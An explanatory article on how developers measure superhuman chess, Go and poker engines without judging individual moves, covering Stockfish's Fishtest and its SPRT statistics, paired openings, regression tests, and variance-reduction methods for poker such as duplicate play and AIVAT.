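# How Developers Tested Superhuman Game Engines Without Judging Their Moves

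## Why nobody could mark the engines' moves

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, checkers, Go or poker. Programmers began writing engines in the 1950s, and for about forty years a strong human player could point out the bad moves in an engine's games. Between 1994 and 2017, engines overtook the best human players in all four games. Their developers could then no longer tell a good move from a bad one by looking at it, yet the engines kept improving. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers maintain, said version 18 was already stronger than any human on low-end hardware. Version 19, which they released in September 2026, gained up to 44 more points on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale for chess players. They measured that gain, and found many faults along the way, without judging the moves.

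### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine has two main parts, the search and the evaluation. The search tries out moves, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. The tree soon grows too large to follow to the end of the game, so the search stops somewhere and passes the last position on each branch to the evaluation, which turns it into a number. The number is usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and is positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) explains that search depth is the number of single moves the engine looks ahead, so a depth of 10 covers five moves by each side.

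The engine then works back from the ends of the tree, assuming each side picks its best move. Suppose White can play A or B. The engine has finished searching A and found that White comes out 30 centipawns ahead against Black's best reply. It starts on B, and the first reply it tries leaves White 100 centipawns behind. Because Black can choose that reply, B is worth at most −100, and the engine can drop it without trying Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result. Modern engines add riskier shortcuts, which skip or shorten the search of moves that merely look poor.

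For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. It counted the pieces and adjusted the total for factors such as pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network as an alternative. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. They removed the handwritten evaluation entirely in 2024, with version 16.1. For version 19 they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. An expert could dispute a handwritten bonus for a safe king, but nobody can dispute a network's weights in that way, and the scores used to train it also came from engines.

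Leela examines far fewer positions than Stockfish because its network is much larger and slower. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* gives about 40,000 positions a second for Leela and about 50 million for Stockfish with its first network. Leela also uses a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which makes many passes down the tree, each steered towards moves that the network rates as promising or that turned out well on earlier passes. Strong Go engines search the same way. The number of positions that a Go engine examines before it moves is its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

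Poker needs a different approach because the players cannot see each other's cards. If a program bet with every good hand and folded every bad one, its opponent could soon infer its cards from its bets. Poker programs therefore use a mixed strategy, which gives each action in a situation a probability, say 70% for a raise and 30% for a call, and choose at random according to those probabilities. Developers of two-player poker programs aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option at random a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that on average. An equilibrium strategy for two-player poker is also unbeatable on average if the players alternate seats, but the game is so large that programs usually only approximate one.

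A single poker decision is even harder to mark than a chess move. When an equilibrium mixes raising and calling, both actions earn the same on average against an equilibrium opponent, so neither is a mistake. Any mistake may lie in the 70–30 split between them, which a single hand can't reveal.

### The test oracle

In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether a program's output is right or wrong. Barr, Harman and colleagues' survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, which draws on 694 publications, credits William Howden with introducing the term in 1978. A tester can easily check a program that squares numbers by multiplying the input by itself and comparing the results. Where no specification defines the correct output, testers can compare the output with an earlier version's, check known relations between outputs, or watch for obvious failures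 such as a crash. If these methods fall short, the last resort is a person who knows roughly what the program should do.

That last resort needs a person who knows more than the program. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) ask how a tester can claim that a chess engine's evaluation is wrong, or that a better move exists, if the engine plays better than any potential tester. Martin and colleagues answer that the tester cannot, since top players now rely on engines for their evaluations. Every chess position does have a correct evaluation, which is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, but nobody knows it except in positions with so few pieces that a computer has worked out every continuation.

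Human players lost the role of oracle at different times in different games. In checkers, the University of Alberta's program Chinook played Marion Tinsley for the world title in August 1994. Tinsley withdrew for health reasons after six draws, so the date marks a change of champion more than a demonstration of superiority. Chinook then defended the title in two further matches. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017) quotes a 2016 remark in which the Go player Ke Jie cited that date to show how long Go players had held out against computers. They held out until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. *Go wins for Google AI program* (Banks, 2016) reported the first two wins. In heads-up (two-player) poker, Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus beat four professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em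 in January 2017.

### Positions with known best moves

While experts could still judge moves better than the engines, developers could test an engine on a list of positions for which experts had identified the best moves. Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec designed the standard test for chess in 1982. It has 24 positions, half tactical and half strategic, and all but two have a single best move. In the version on the Kopec Chess Services site, the player or program has two minutes for each position and may name up to four moves in order of preference. The expert's move earns one point if it is listed first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 1/4 if fourth.

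Benn and Kopec, in *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, gave a variant of the test to six commercial engines in the early 1990s. The scores ranged from 11 to 15. The best engine, M-Chess, found all 12 tactical moves but only 3 of the 12 strategic ones, and every engine showed some bias toward tactics. The test was useful for revealing this bias, which a rating alone could not have shown, but it measured strength less well. Four of the engines also had ratings on a Swedish list, each based on hundreds of games, and the test's estimates were roughly 170 to 260 points higher. Benn and Kopec were reassured that the order was the same, but this is weak evidence with only four engines, two of them tied on the test.

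They acknowledged that twenty-four positions cannot represent chess, that the "best move" is sometimes debatable, and that programmers might have tuned their engines to the set, which had been public for ten years. Their conversion table also gave every score from 17 to 24 the same rating of "2400+", about the level of an international master, so the test could not separate an engine slightly above that level from one far above it.

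Programs also came close to perfect scores on other collections. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, solved 297 of 299 positions from Fred Reinfeld's 1945 book *Win at Chess*. A 1998 web page, *Chess Tests*, offered especially hard positions on the grounds that most problems meant for people were too easy to test a program. Go programs were still weak enough to be tested by the older method, and the *Computer Go Test Collection* followed the Bratko-Kopec example with positions meant to cover all aspects of Go.

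Harder positions need a labeller who can solve them, so test makers used engines. Dann Corbit described the process in the TalkChess forum thread *Bishop Verses Knight EPD test suite*. Corbit and a collaborator would start with some 200 plausible positions, for instance ones where the engine Rybka had played the candidate move in a slow game and won. They analysed each position for at least an hour with Rybka on a four-processor machine, consulted several other top engines, and discarded the position if another move looked nearly as good. The resulting answer key contains only the moves that engines choose when given more time, so a test built on it measures how fast an engine finds those moves. Any error the engines share is recorded as the right answer.

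Go researchers had a much larger answer key in the moves that strong players had made. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games and graded it by how often it predicted the expert's move. It did so in 55% of positions, about as accurately as a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, and without any search it beat the older program GnuGo in 97% of games. Agreement with experts was a fair guide to progress until programs stopped learning from people. A graph in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) shows that AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself from scratch and far surpassed human players, chose the professional's move only about half the time. The two percentages come from different collections of games, so the gap between them means little, but grading by agreement would have placed AlphaGo Zero no higher than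 the much weaker 2014 network.

Some of the disagreements were probably errors in the answer key. After the fourth game against Lee, people had begun to reconsider moves they used to regard as bad, according to a comment in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*.

### What the rules still settled

A short program could still check which moves were legal and who had won, because the rules of the games define both. Barr and colleagues would class the rules as a partial oracle, one that can judge some outputs and not others. A referee program can reject an illegal move and record a checkmate, but it cannot judge whether a legal move was wise. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. People can easily evaluate a chess engine over whole games, by checking whether it won, but they cannot establish how good its individual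 moves are.

Developers can also repeat games easily. In one of the first tests of Stockfish's neural network, the developers ran 60,000 games in which each side had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Because an engine is software, developers can save an exact copy of it, whereas nobody could replay the 1994 checkers match with Tinsley in better health. A developer can run last year's engine unchanged, restart it from any position, or play it against a copy that differs by one line of code.

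These resources are enough to grade an engine that no chess player has looked at. For *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had AI coding agents write 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages, including Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight commands. Acher and Jézéquel could apply the same checks to every engine: whether it generates the correct number of legal continuations, whether its games follow the rules, and how many points it scores against opponents of known strength.

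The Elo system turns those points into a rating. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76 and 400 gives 0.91. Testers use the formula in reverse. From an observed average score s they estimate the Elo difference as

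D = −400 × log₁₀(1/s − 1).

Stockfish with the network won 24,193 of those 60,000 games against the version with the handwritten evaluation, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Its average score was 0.630, which the formula converts to a difference of about 93 points. This number is relative and has no meaning outside the group of players that produced it. Acher and Jézéquel warn that a rating of 1800 from games between engines is not equivalent to an 1800 from human tournaments.

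### Strength, correctness and the worst case

Three questions about an engine are easy to confuse: whether a new version is stronger than the old one, whether a particular output is correct, and how badly the program can fail. Evidence about one may be almost no help in answering the others.

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, which converts to an Elo difference of 241 points. Had Lee won one more game, the difference would have been 70, so five games give only a rough idea of relative strength. The results also don't show whether most of the moves were good, since a winner can make mistakes that the loser fails to punish. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, with a strategy that Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory* (2019) describes as extreme and all-or-nothing. That win proved that AlphaGo could lose, but not how often it would lose to someone who had studied its weaknesses and played only to exploit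 them.

More games against the same opponents would estimate an engine's strength more precisely but would not show how badly it could do against other opponents. A rock-paper-scissors program that always plays rock breaks even against opponents who choose at random, however many games it plays, but loses every game to an opponent who notices the pattern.

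## Testing each change by playing thousands of games

Stockfish's developers made matches between two versions of an engine a routine test. Anyone may propose a change, but if it could affect how the engine plays, the changed version must first play the current one, often for more than 100,000 games. The matches run on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that the developers introduced with version 3 of the engine.

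### The path of one change

A change from May 2025 followed the usual testing process. It made a penalty in the engine's code depend partly on search depth, according to the project log reproduced in the Open Chess forum thread *Stockfish*.

According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, the developer edits a copy of the code, compiles it and runs a command that searches a fixed set of positions and prints how many positions it examined in total. That total, 2,251,724 for the May 2025 change, is the version's signature. The developer then fills in a web form with the location of the code, the signature and a short description.

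From there the work is automatic. As Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains, each volunteer's computer downloads the source code of both versions, a file of openings and a program that manages the games. The computer then compiles the two engines, plays a batch of games and uploads the results. The server keeps the queue, adds up the results from all the machines and determines when to end the test.

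The first match uses a short time control, ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. The May 2025 change won 8,358 of these games, lost 8,050 and drew 15,240, and passed. The second match uses a minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. The new version won 45,524 of these games, lost 44,920 and drew 87,276, a lead of about 1.2 Elo, and passed again. The short match filters out bad ideas with less computing time. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* estimates that a single processor core needs about two minutes for four short games and about twelve for four long ones.

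The developer can then ask the maintainers to merge the change. They review the code and may still refuse it, but no one has to judge a move at any stage. The maintainers want changes to be small, and a complicated one needs a large benefit. Their guide calls any change that adds ten lines or more a "hippopotamus".

The test records can still be wrong. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) records that the maintainers withdrew a merged change in May 2026 after noticing that its two linked tests were for different code. The website reprints the log entry for each development version and plays its own matches with that version.

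### When to stop a match

Fishtest uses the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) to decide when to end a match. The test compares two hypotheses as results arrive and stops once the evidence for either one passes a limit set in advance. With fixed-length matches, Fishtest would waste most of its games on ideas that were plainly bad after the first few thousand. SPRT avoids that waste and also keeps developers from stopping whenever the new version is ahead, which would often be during a lucky streak.

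The first hypothesis is that the new version's expected score per game is s₀, for instance 0.5 if the change doesn't affect the engine's strength. The second is that the new version has a slightly higher expected score, s₁. After each game, the server calculates the probability of the result under each hypothesis and divides the second probability by the first. The product of these ratios over all the games is the likelihood ratio. Its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), starts at zero and rises or falls with each result.

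Fishtest accepts the change when the likelihood ratio reaches 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits come from the error rates. If s₁ is correct, the match should end in acceptance 95% of the time. Every sequence of results that leads to acceptance is about 19 times less probable if s₀ is correct, so a worthless change should pass about 95%/19 = 5% of the time. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit. A contributor to the TalkChess thread *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site* worked out from Fishtest's code that the limits in logarithms are ±ln 19, or ±2.94.

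A normal approximation turns the LLR into a formula that anyone can apply to a posted result. Let x be the score of one game (1, ½ or 0) and v its variance. Under a normal distribution with mean s, the logarithm of the probability of x is −(x − s)²/(2v) plus a constant. One game therefore adds

[(x − s₀)² − (x − s₁)²] / (2v) = (s₁ − s₀)(2x − s₀ − s₁) / (2v).

Over N games with mean score m, the total is

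LLR = N(s₁ − s₀)(2m − s₀ − s₁) / (2v).

Individual game scores are far from normally distributed, but the normal approximation is good over thousands of games. Nobody knows v beforehand, so Fishtest estimates it from the results. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* calls this version the generalized SPRT.

The LLR rises only if the mean score is above the midpoint between s₀ and s₁. The formula also explains why a test for a gain of 3 Elo takes more games than a test for 5, which puzzled Grant in *A question about SPRT* because the smaller gain seemed easier to prove. If s₁ is correct, each game adds (s₁ − s₀)²/(2v) to the LLR on average, so halving the gap between s₀ and s₁ makes the test about four times as long.

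### A result that 233,707 games did not settle

Blass, in *SPRT questions*, asked about an older Fishtest result in which the new version had won 38,339 games, lost 37,483 and drawn 157,885. The mean score is

m = (38,339 + 157,885/2) / 233,707 = 0.50183,

and the variance per game is 0.0811. Near an even score, 0.001 of a point per game is worth about 0.69 Elo, so the lead comes to 1.3 Elo. The standard error of the mean is √(0.0811/233,707) = 0.00059, which makes the 95% margin about ±0.8 Elo. The change looked like a small improvement, and yet Fishtest's LLR was only 0.72.

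The cause was the choice of hypotheses. The test compared 0 with 4.5 on the BayesElo scale, which comes from a rating model that treats draws separately. At this draw rate, 4.5 BayesElo is about 2.45 ordinary Elo. The midpoint was about 1.22 Elo, so a result of 1.27 hardly favours either hypothesis.

With hypotheses of 0 and 2 ordinary Elo, s₁ is 0.502878 and the same games give

LLR = 233,707 × 0.002878 × 0.000785 / (2 × 0.0811) = 3.25,

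which is a pass. With 0.5 and 2.5 Elo, the LLR would be about −2.7, close to a rejection. None of these numbers contradicts the others, because each answers a different question. A gain of 1.3 Elo is nearer to 2 than to 0, but also nearer to 0.5 than to 2.5.

Developers must therefore decide which gains are worth having, and set the bounds accordingly, before they see the result. Another forum member calculated that this change would have passed with an upper bound of 3.8 BayesElo instead of 4.5. The change's author, who posts as lucasart, replied that picking a bound after the fact was "not serious". Picking one afterward would also invalidate the 5% error rate, since almost any small lead passes under some pair of bounds.

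Lucasart also simulated 50,000 matches for each of several true strengths, using the original bounds.

| True gain (Elo) | Chance of passing | Average number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 35,203 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 46,648 |
| 1.0 | 38% | 56,441 |
| 1.25 | 53% | 57,315 |
| 2.0 | 87% | 44,203 |
| 3.0 | 99% | 25,580 |

Tests run longest when a change's true Elo gain is near the midpoint between the test's two hypotheses, where the change is almost equally likely to pass or fail. Even so, a change worth 1.25 Elo had only a 1% chance of needing more than 224,661 games, so this test was unusually slow. At the last count in the thread, it had reached 279,297 games and an LLR of 1.79, still short of the limit.

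### Openings and pairs of games

Blass also doubted the SPRT's assumption that results are independent. The two versions play each opening twice, once from each side, so the two games are related. Fishtest now uses that relationship.

The matches need set openings because two nearly identical engines would otherwise play similar games over and over. For years the openings were roughly balanced and most games were draws, which give little information about which of two close versions is stronger. In long matches of January 2020, about three in four games were draws. Pohl, in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, announced a switch to openings that give one side a clear advantage, and expected draws to fall from around 90% to around 50%. In the long match of May 2025, 49% of games were draws.

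An unbalanced opening would be unfair in a single game, so each version plays both sides of it. If the opening is so good for White that White wins both games, the pair is level. Counting the games separately would record a win and a loss, which add as much random variation as any two decisive games. Fishtest bases its statistics on how often each of the five possible pair scores (0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2 points) occurs.

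In the long match of May 2025, the new version scored 0 points in 91 pairs, ½ in 19,130, 1 in 49,813, 1½ in 19,736 and 2 in 90. The variance per game is 0.127 if the games are treated as independent, but 0.056 when calculated from the pair scores. Without pairing, the developers would have needed about 2.3 times as many games for the same precision. The difference between the two variances also measures how lopsided the openings were. Its square root is 0.27, so the favoured side's expected score was typically about 0.77, which is 0.27 above an even score.

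Fishtest states its current bounds in normalized Elo, which divides the lead by the random variation in the results:

normalized Elo = (800 / ln 10) × (m − 0.5) / σ ≈ 347 (m − 0.5) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation per game, calculated from pairs. The May 2025 change led by 0.0017 of a point per game with σ = 0.236, or 2.5 normalized Elo. The bounds for its long match were 0.5 and 2.5. Entering them in the LLR formula, with the variance from the pairs, gives 2.95, the same figure as in the log. One ordinary Elo point is worth about two normalized points under these conditions.

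The advantage of this unit is that the expected length of a test depends only on the bounds. With BayesElo, the factor for converting to ordinary Elo varied with the number of draws. It was 0.734 in a case from *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever* and about 0.54 in Blass's example.

Developers also use normalized Elo to choose openings. They have a version play itself for 60,000 games with a 30% time handicap. The copy with more time should win, and the better set of openings is the one that gives that copy a larger lead in normalized Elo. The *Fishtest faq* reports that unbalanced openings are definitely better than balanced ones by this test.

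*UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* criticises these openings, citing a test of 1,000 games in which one copy of the engine could search twice as many positions as the other. The copy with the advantage still lost 122 games. The tester concluded that about a quarter of the openings were too lopsided for even a doubled search to win the pair of games, so an improvement of 1 or 2 Elo would have no chance of showing in them. Such openings waste games, but they don't favour either version.

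### Simplifications, tuning and faulty machines

If the maintainers accepted only changes that made the engine stronger, the code would keep growing. Developers therefore use an easier test for changes that remove code, with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 normalized Elo. It checks whether the simplification weakens the engine, and a change with no effect will usually pass.

A slightly harmful change can pass too. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) records a version with a simplified formula that played 517,472 short games, winning 133,271, losing 133,575 and drawing 250,626. It passed despite having 304 more losses than wins, because its result of −0.4 normalized Elo was nearer to 0.25 than to −1.75. The margin of error was about ±0.9, so the change could have lost more than 1 normalized Elo or gained a little. The simplified version finished ahead at two longer time controls,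 by 144 wins and by 164, which brought the total to 671,730 games.

Many changes only adjust numbers in the code, and Fishtest can search for better values automatically. The method's name is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. Stockfish's guide reduces it to a loop of two steps. For a parameter with value p, two copies of the engine play a pair of games, one using p + c and the other p − c. The server then replaces p with

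p + c × r × (wins − losses),

counting wins and losses from the side of the copy with the higher value. If p is 100, c is 10 and r is 0.01, the copies use 110 and 90. A win and a draw for the first copy raise p to 100.1. One pair says almost nothing about which value is better, but over many thousands of pairs the steps in the right direction outnumber the others. Both c and r shrink as the run goes on, so that the value settles. SPSA can adjust many parameters at once, though the guide warns that tuning too many produces mostly random movement.

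The tuned values then have to pass ordinary matches. The developers tested a set from May 2026 over 78,172 games with bounds of 0 and 2, then over 44,360 games with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026). These are the standard bounds for the short and long matches, but the developers ran both matches at a very long time control.

Volunteers' machines can also introduce errors, so Fishtest checks them with a chi-squared test. For each machine, the server compares the number of pairs with each of the five scores to the number expected from the average of all machines, then adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the five scores. At the rates of the May 2025 match, a machine that had played 1,000 pairs should have about 560 level pairs. If it had only 480, that score alone would add 80²/560, or 11.4, to a total that is normally about 4.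 The test page marks large deviations in yellow or red. One large deviation may be chance, but a machine that deviates regularly is worth investigating.

The check relies only on the assumption that all machines should produce similar results, so it requires no knowledge of chess. It can't reveal an error common to all of them, and machines with nothing wrong with them may also produce different results. For example, the neural network runs faster on some processors than on others, so the Elo difference measured in matches between the network and the old handwritten evaluation depended on which volunteers' machines were connected.

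### Changes that passed and made the engine worse

Fishtest runs so many tests that some bad changes are bound to pass. At the standard bounds, a change with no effect on playing strength has a 5% chance of passing the short match and a smaller chance of passing the long one, so fewer than 1 in 400 should pass both. But developers can resubmit a failed idea slightly altered. With five tries, the chance that an idea with no effect passes the short match at least once rises to 23%. The *Fishtest faq* therefore sets a limit of four or five tries.

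In January 2020 the maintainers removed five changes at once. Each had passed as an improvement, but a regression test showed that the engine had become weaker. Stockfish's regression tests play the latest version against a fixed earlier release, so they measure the combined effect of many changes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020) records that the maintainers then tested the removal of each change as a simplification, and all five removals passed. The version with all five removed won 1,079 games and lost 964. After the removal, a new regression test was neutral, and the maintainers decided to make the SPRT bounds stricter.

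Forum members disagreed about the cause in *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches*, a thread Deberger (2020) started. Deberger suspected the fault lay in the common assumption that gains from small, independent changes add up. Lucasart blamed repeated attempts and short-match bounds that filtered out almost nothing. Another contributor, Michel, pointed out that most submitted changes are at best neutral, with true values spread around −1 Elo. That makes lucasart's explanation more plausible, because the fewer good changes are submitted, the larger the share of passing changes that got through by luck. The successful removals show that the five changes were not worth keeping, but not whether those changes passed their original tests by luck or worked alone and interfered with each other.

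Even good changes tend to look better than they are, because a match that ends in a pass has often ended on a run of good results. The *Fishtest faq* warns that a regression test will typically show a smaller gain than the sum of the gains measured since the last one. It also says the developers run regression tests to follow progress and not to detect regressions, which the tests for single changes are supposed to prevent, but in 2020 the regression test caught the problem.

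### How far the games have taken Stockfish

For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept 200, and volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. The volume has grown since. robertnurnberg's archive, *fishtest pgns*, which contains only games with long time controls, has about 241 million games from 2024, compared with 128 million from 2022. When a developer recalibrated the engine's displayed scores in September 2026, versions from eleven days in August supplied 2,046,412 suitable games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026).

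The gains per release remain large compared with the 1 or 2 Elo of a typical change.

| Release | Opponent | Elo gain (up to) | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1 (2025) | 17 | 20 | nearly 2 |
| 18 (January 2026) | 17 | 46 | 4 |
| 19 (September 2026) | 18 | 44 | more than 3 |

The figures come from the announcements of Stockfish 17.1, 18 and 19. A post in *SPCC* reports that a regression test in December 2025 put the development version about 100 normalized Elo ahead of version 17, with a margin of 3. This agrees with the 46 ordinary Elo points announced a few weeks later.

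*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research progress, converts Stockfish's Elo gains into equivalent gains in computer speed, with 99 points equal to a doubling of speed. By this conversion, version 19 plays about as well as version 18 would on a computer 36% faster.

The survey's graph of Stockfish's progress also has a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers adopted the neural network. Programmers of shogi, or Japanese chess, had invented the idea, as Stockfish's announcement of version 12 acknowledges, so it did not come out of thousands of small trials. Developers could use Fishtest to confirm that the network was better once someone had brought it to Stockfish, but Fishtest can only compare the versions that people submit.

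### What a match between two versions can miss

The matches rank versions without measuring how far any of them is from perfect play. If Stockfish drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would be 191 Elo stronger. If it drew nine games in ten, the gap would be only 35. Developers can't distinguish these cases by playing versions against each other, however many games they run. An outside opponent can at least prove there is room for improvement, as DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero did when it beat Stockfish in a 2017 match. Two years later, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11 was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost.

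Faults that both versions share are harder to detect. A new version differs from the old one by a few lines, so the two usually misjudge the same positions in the same way. If both misjudge a certain kind of fortress, a position where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, neither can exploit the other's mistake, and the fault doesn't affect the score. Version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than its predecessors and corrects a rare error involving repeated positions, en passant captures and pinned pieces. Earlier versions had played hundreds of millions of games with these weaknesses.

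A fault that only one version has may be too rare to show up in match results. If it loses half a point once in 10,000 games, it lowers the engine's rating by 0.035 Elo. At the variance of the May 2025 match, it would take about 90 million games for that loss to reach twice its standard error. Averages can also hide more common weaknesses. Version 16.1 introduced a second, smaller network for some positions. Removing it in version 19 made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed.

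Match programs often save time by stopping a game early and deciding the result from the engines' own evaluations. Fishtest does this unless a developer turns the option off. In a sample command from the guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, an engine loses once its own evaluation has put it at least 400 centipawns behind for three moves in a row. If the position was actually a draw, the program still records a loss, and nobody learns of the mistake.

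Results also depend on how much time the engines have. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that in August 2026 the developers adopted a network that was slightly slower than the old one but evaluated positions better. At very long time controls, the better evaluation outweighed the lost speed. Ten-second games might not have shown this, so the testing guide allows developers to test such changes directly in longer games.

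The choice of openings matters at least as much. In *Stockfish 17.1*, Uski had versions 17.1 and 17 play 400 games from a different set of openings. The newer version won 2, lost 7 and drew 391. That puts it about 4 Elo behind, with a margin of error of about 5, whereas the official tests had it up to 20 ahead. The sample is too small to show that version 17.1 was weaker, but it suggests that most of its advantage disappeared in more balanced positions. A contributor to *The trouble with UHO* found that unbalanced openings greatly exaggerate Elo differences, though the same engine usually still wins. *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* quotes a maintainer who was satisfied with unbalanced openings overall but knew of a case where the two kinds gave quite different results. Changes that have passed on one set of openings are also likely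 to look worse on another, because the developers selected them for doing well on the first.

Finally, the procedure relies on strength being roughly transitive, so that a version that beats its predecessor also beats earlier versions. In principle, successive versions could instead form a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, with each one passing its test against the last. Stockfish's regression tests would expose a circle that led back to the fixed release, as would the 20,000 games that Next Chess Move plays between each development version and an older one. Those tests only use versions of Stockfish as opponents, but tournaments bring in other engines. When version 15 came out, Stockfish had won 16 game pairs and lost none in the ongoing final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. However, tournament opponents are designed to play good chess, not to find a particular weakness in Stockfish.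 In Go, researchers who trained programs to find weaknesses discovered an exploit that self-play had missed, and poker programs that were evenly matched against each other differed in how much a perfectly chosen opponent could win from them.

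## Removing luck from poker matches

Stockfish's developers can detect a tiny improvement by running another 100,000 games. Poker developers can do the same when two programs play each other, but not when a program plays professionals, who get tired and have to be paid. Poker also involves more luck, since the better player may lose a short match by drawing weaker cards or bluffing at the wrong moments.

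Researchers give poker results in milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand, and an mbb is a thousandth of it. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) states that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb per hand.

To see how many hands it takes to detect an edge of 50 mbb, one needs the standard deviation of a single hand. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, measured it over a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em in which a simple program played itself. It was 25.962 chips, with a big blind of 2 chips, so about 12,981 mbb. The 95% margin of error shrinks to 50 mbb after

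N = (1.96 × 12,981 / 50)² ≈ 259,000 hands.

Even then, a program with a true edge of 50 mbb per hand has only about an even chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 528,000 hands. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals, who each spent dozens of hours at the table. It lost by 91 mbb per hand, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the result was still on the edge of statistical significance.

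### Replaying the same cards

In a duplicate match, two programs play a series of hands, then swap seats and play the same cards again with their memories erased. Fishtest similarly has two chess engines play each opening twice, switching colors. People remember the cards, so a duplicate match against humans needs two people and two copies of the program, with one of each in separate rooms. The human in each room gets the cards that the program gets in the other.

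Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, gives figures for limit hold'em, a variant with fixed bet sizes. A single hand between strong players has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb. Averaging two unrelated hands would reduce this to about 3,500, while averaging the two halves of a duplicate deal reduces it to about 1,800. Duplicate play therefore gives the same precision as nearly four times as many ordinary hands.

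The University of Alberta's program Polaris played the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in 2007. In the second of four matches, each of 500 deals, Polaris lost 319 mbb per hand to Laak and won 503 mbb per hand from Eslami. Most of that difference came from the cards, and the two results average to a win of about 90 mbb per hand. The margin of error was still about ±170, too large to show which side had played better.

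Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues add in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* that duplicate play removes only part of the luck. It also scores the two humans as a team, so it doesn't measure how well each of them played.

### Correcting each hand

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed in 2006 to correct the result of each hand for luck. In their example, Alice holds two jacks and Bob holds a six and a five. Alice is well ahead until the first three public cards include two more sixes. Bob wins a large pot, although Alice played better and lost less at the end than most players would have. A fair score would add what those three cards cost Alice back to her result.

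Their method needed an expert to design the rules for valuing a position. In *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, White and Bowling introduced MIVAT, which replaced those rules with values learned from past hands. Both methods correct only for the luck of the cards. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), by Burch and colleagues, also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy the researchers know, which in practice means the program.

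1. Before the match, fix a function that estimates how many chips the program will win from any given situation.
2. After each hand, stop at every deal of cards and at every decision the program made.
3. At each stop, average the estimates for everything that could have happened, weighted by probability, and subtract the estimate for what did happen. The difference is the correction.
4. Add all the corrections to the result of the hand.

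If outcome a has probability p(a) and estimated value u(a), and outcome o occurred, the correction is

k = Σ p(a)u(a) − u(o).

Good luck makes u(o) higher than the average, so the correction is negative. Bad luck makes it positive.

In a simple example game, the program draws one card from a deck of two, one high and one low. With the high card it wins 14 or 10 chips, depending on the opponent's play, and with the low card it loses 8 or 12. All four results are equally likely, so the program's true edge is 1 chip per hand. A good estimator values the high card at +10 and the low card at −10. These values average zero, so the correction subtracts 10 chips after a high card and adds 10 after a low one. A terrible estimator reverses the two values.

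| Card | Chips won | Corrected with good estimates | Corrected with reversed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 4 | 24 |
| High | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Low | −8 | 2 | −18 |
| Low | −12 | −2 | −22 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 | 2.2 | 21.1 |

The researchers need 25 times fewer hands for the same precision with good estimates and about 3.6 times more with reversed ones, but the average is still exactly 1 even when the estimates are reversed. Adding 100 chips to both values in the program's favor would change nothing, because the 100 would appear in both the average and the value subtracted from it, and so cancel out.

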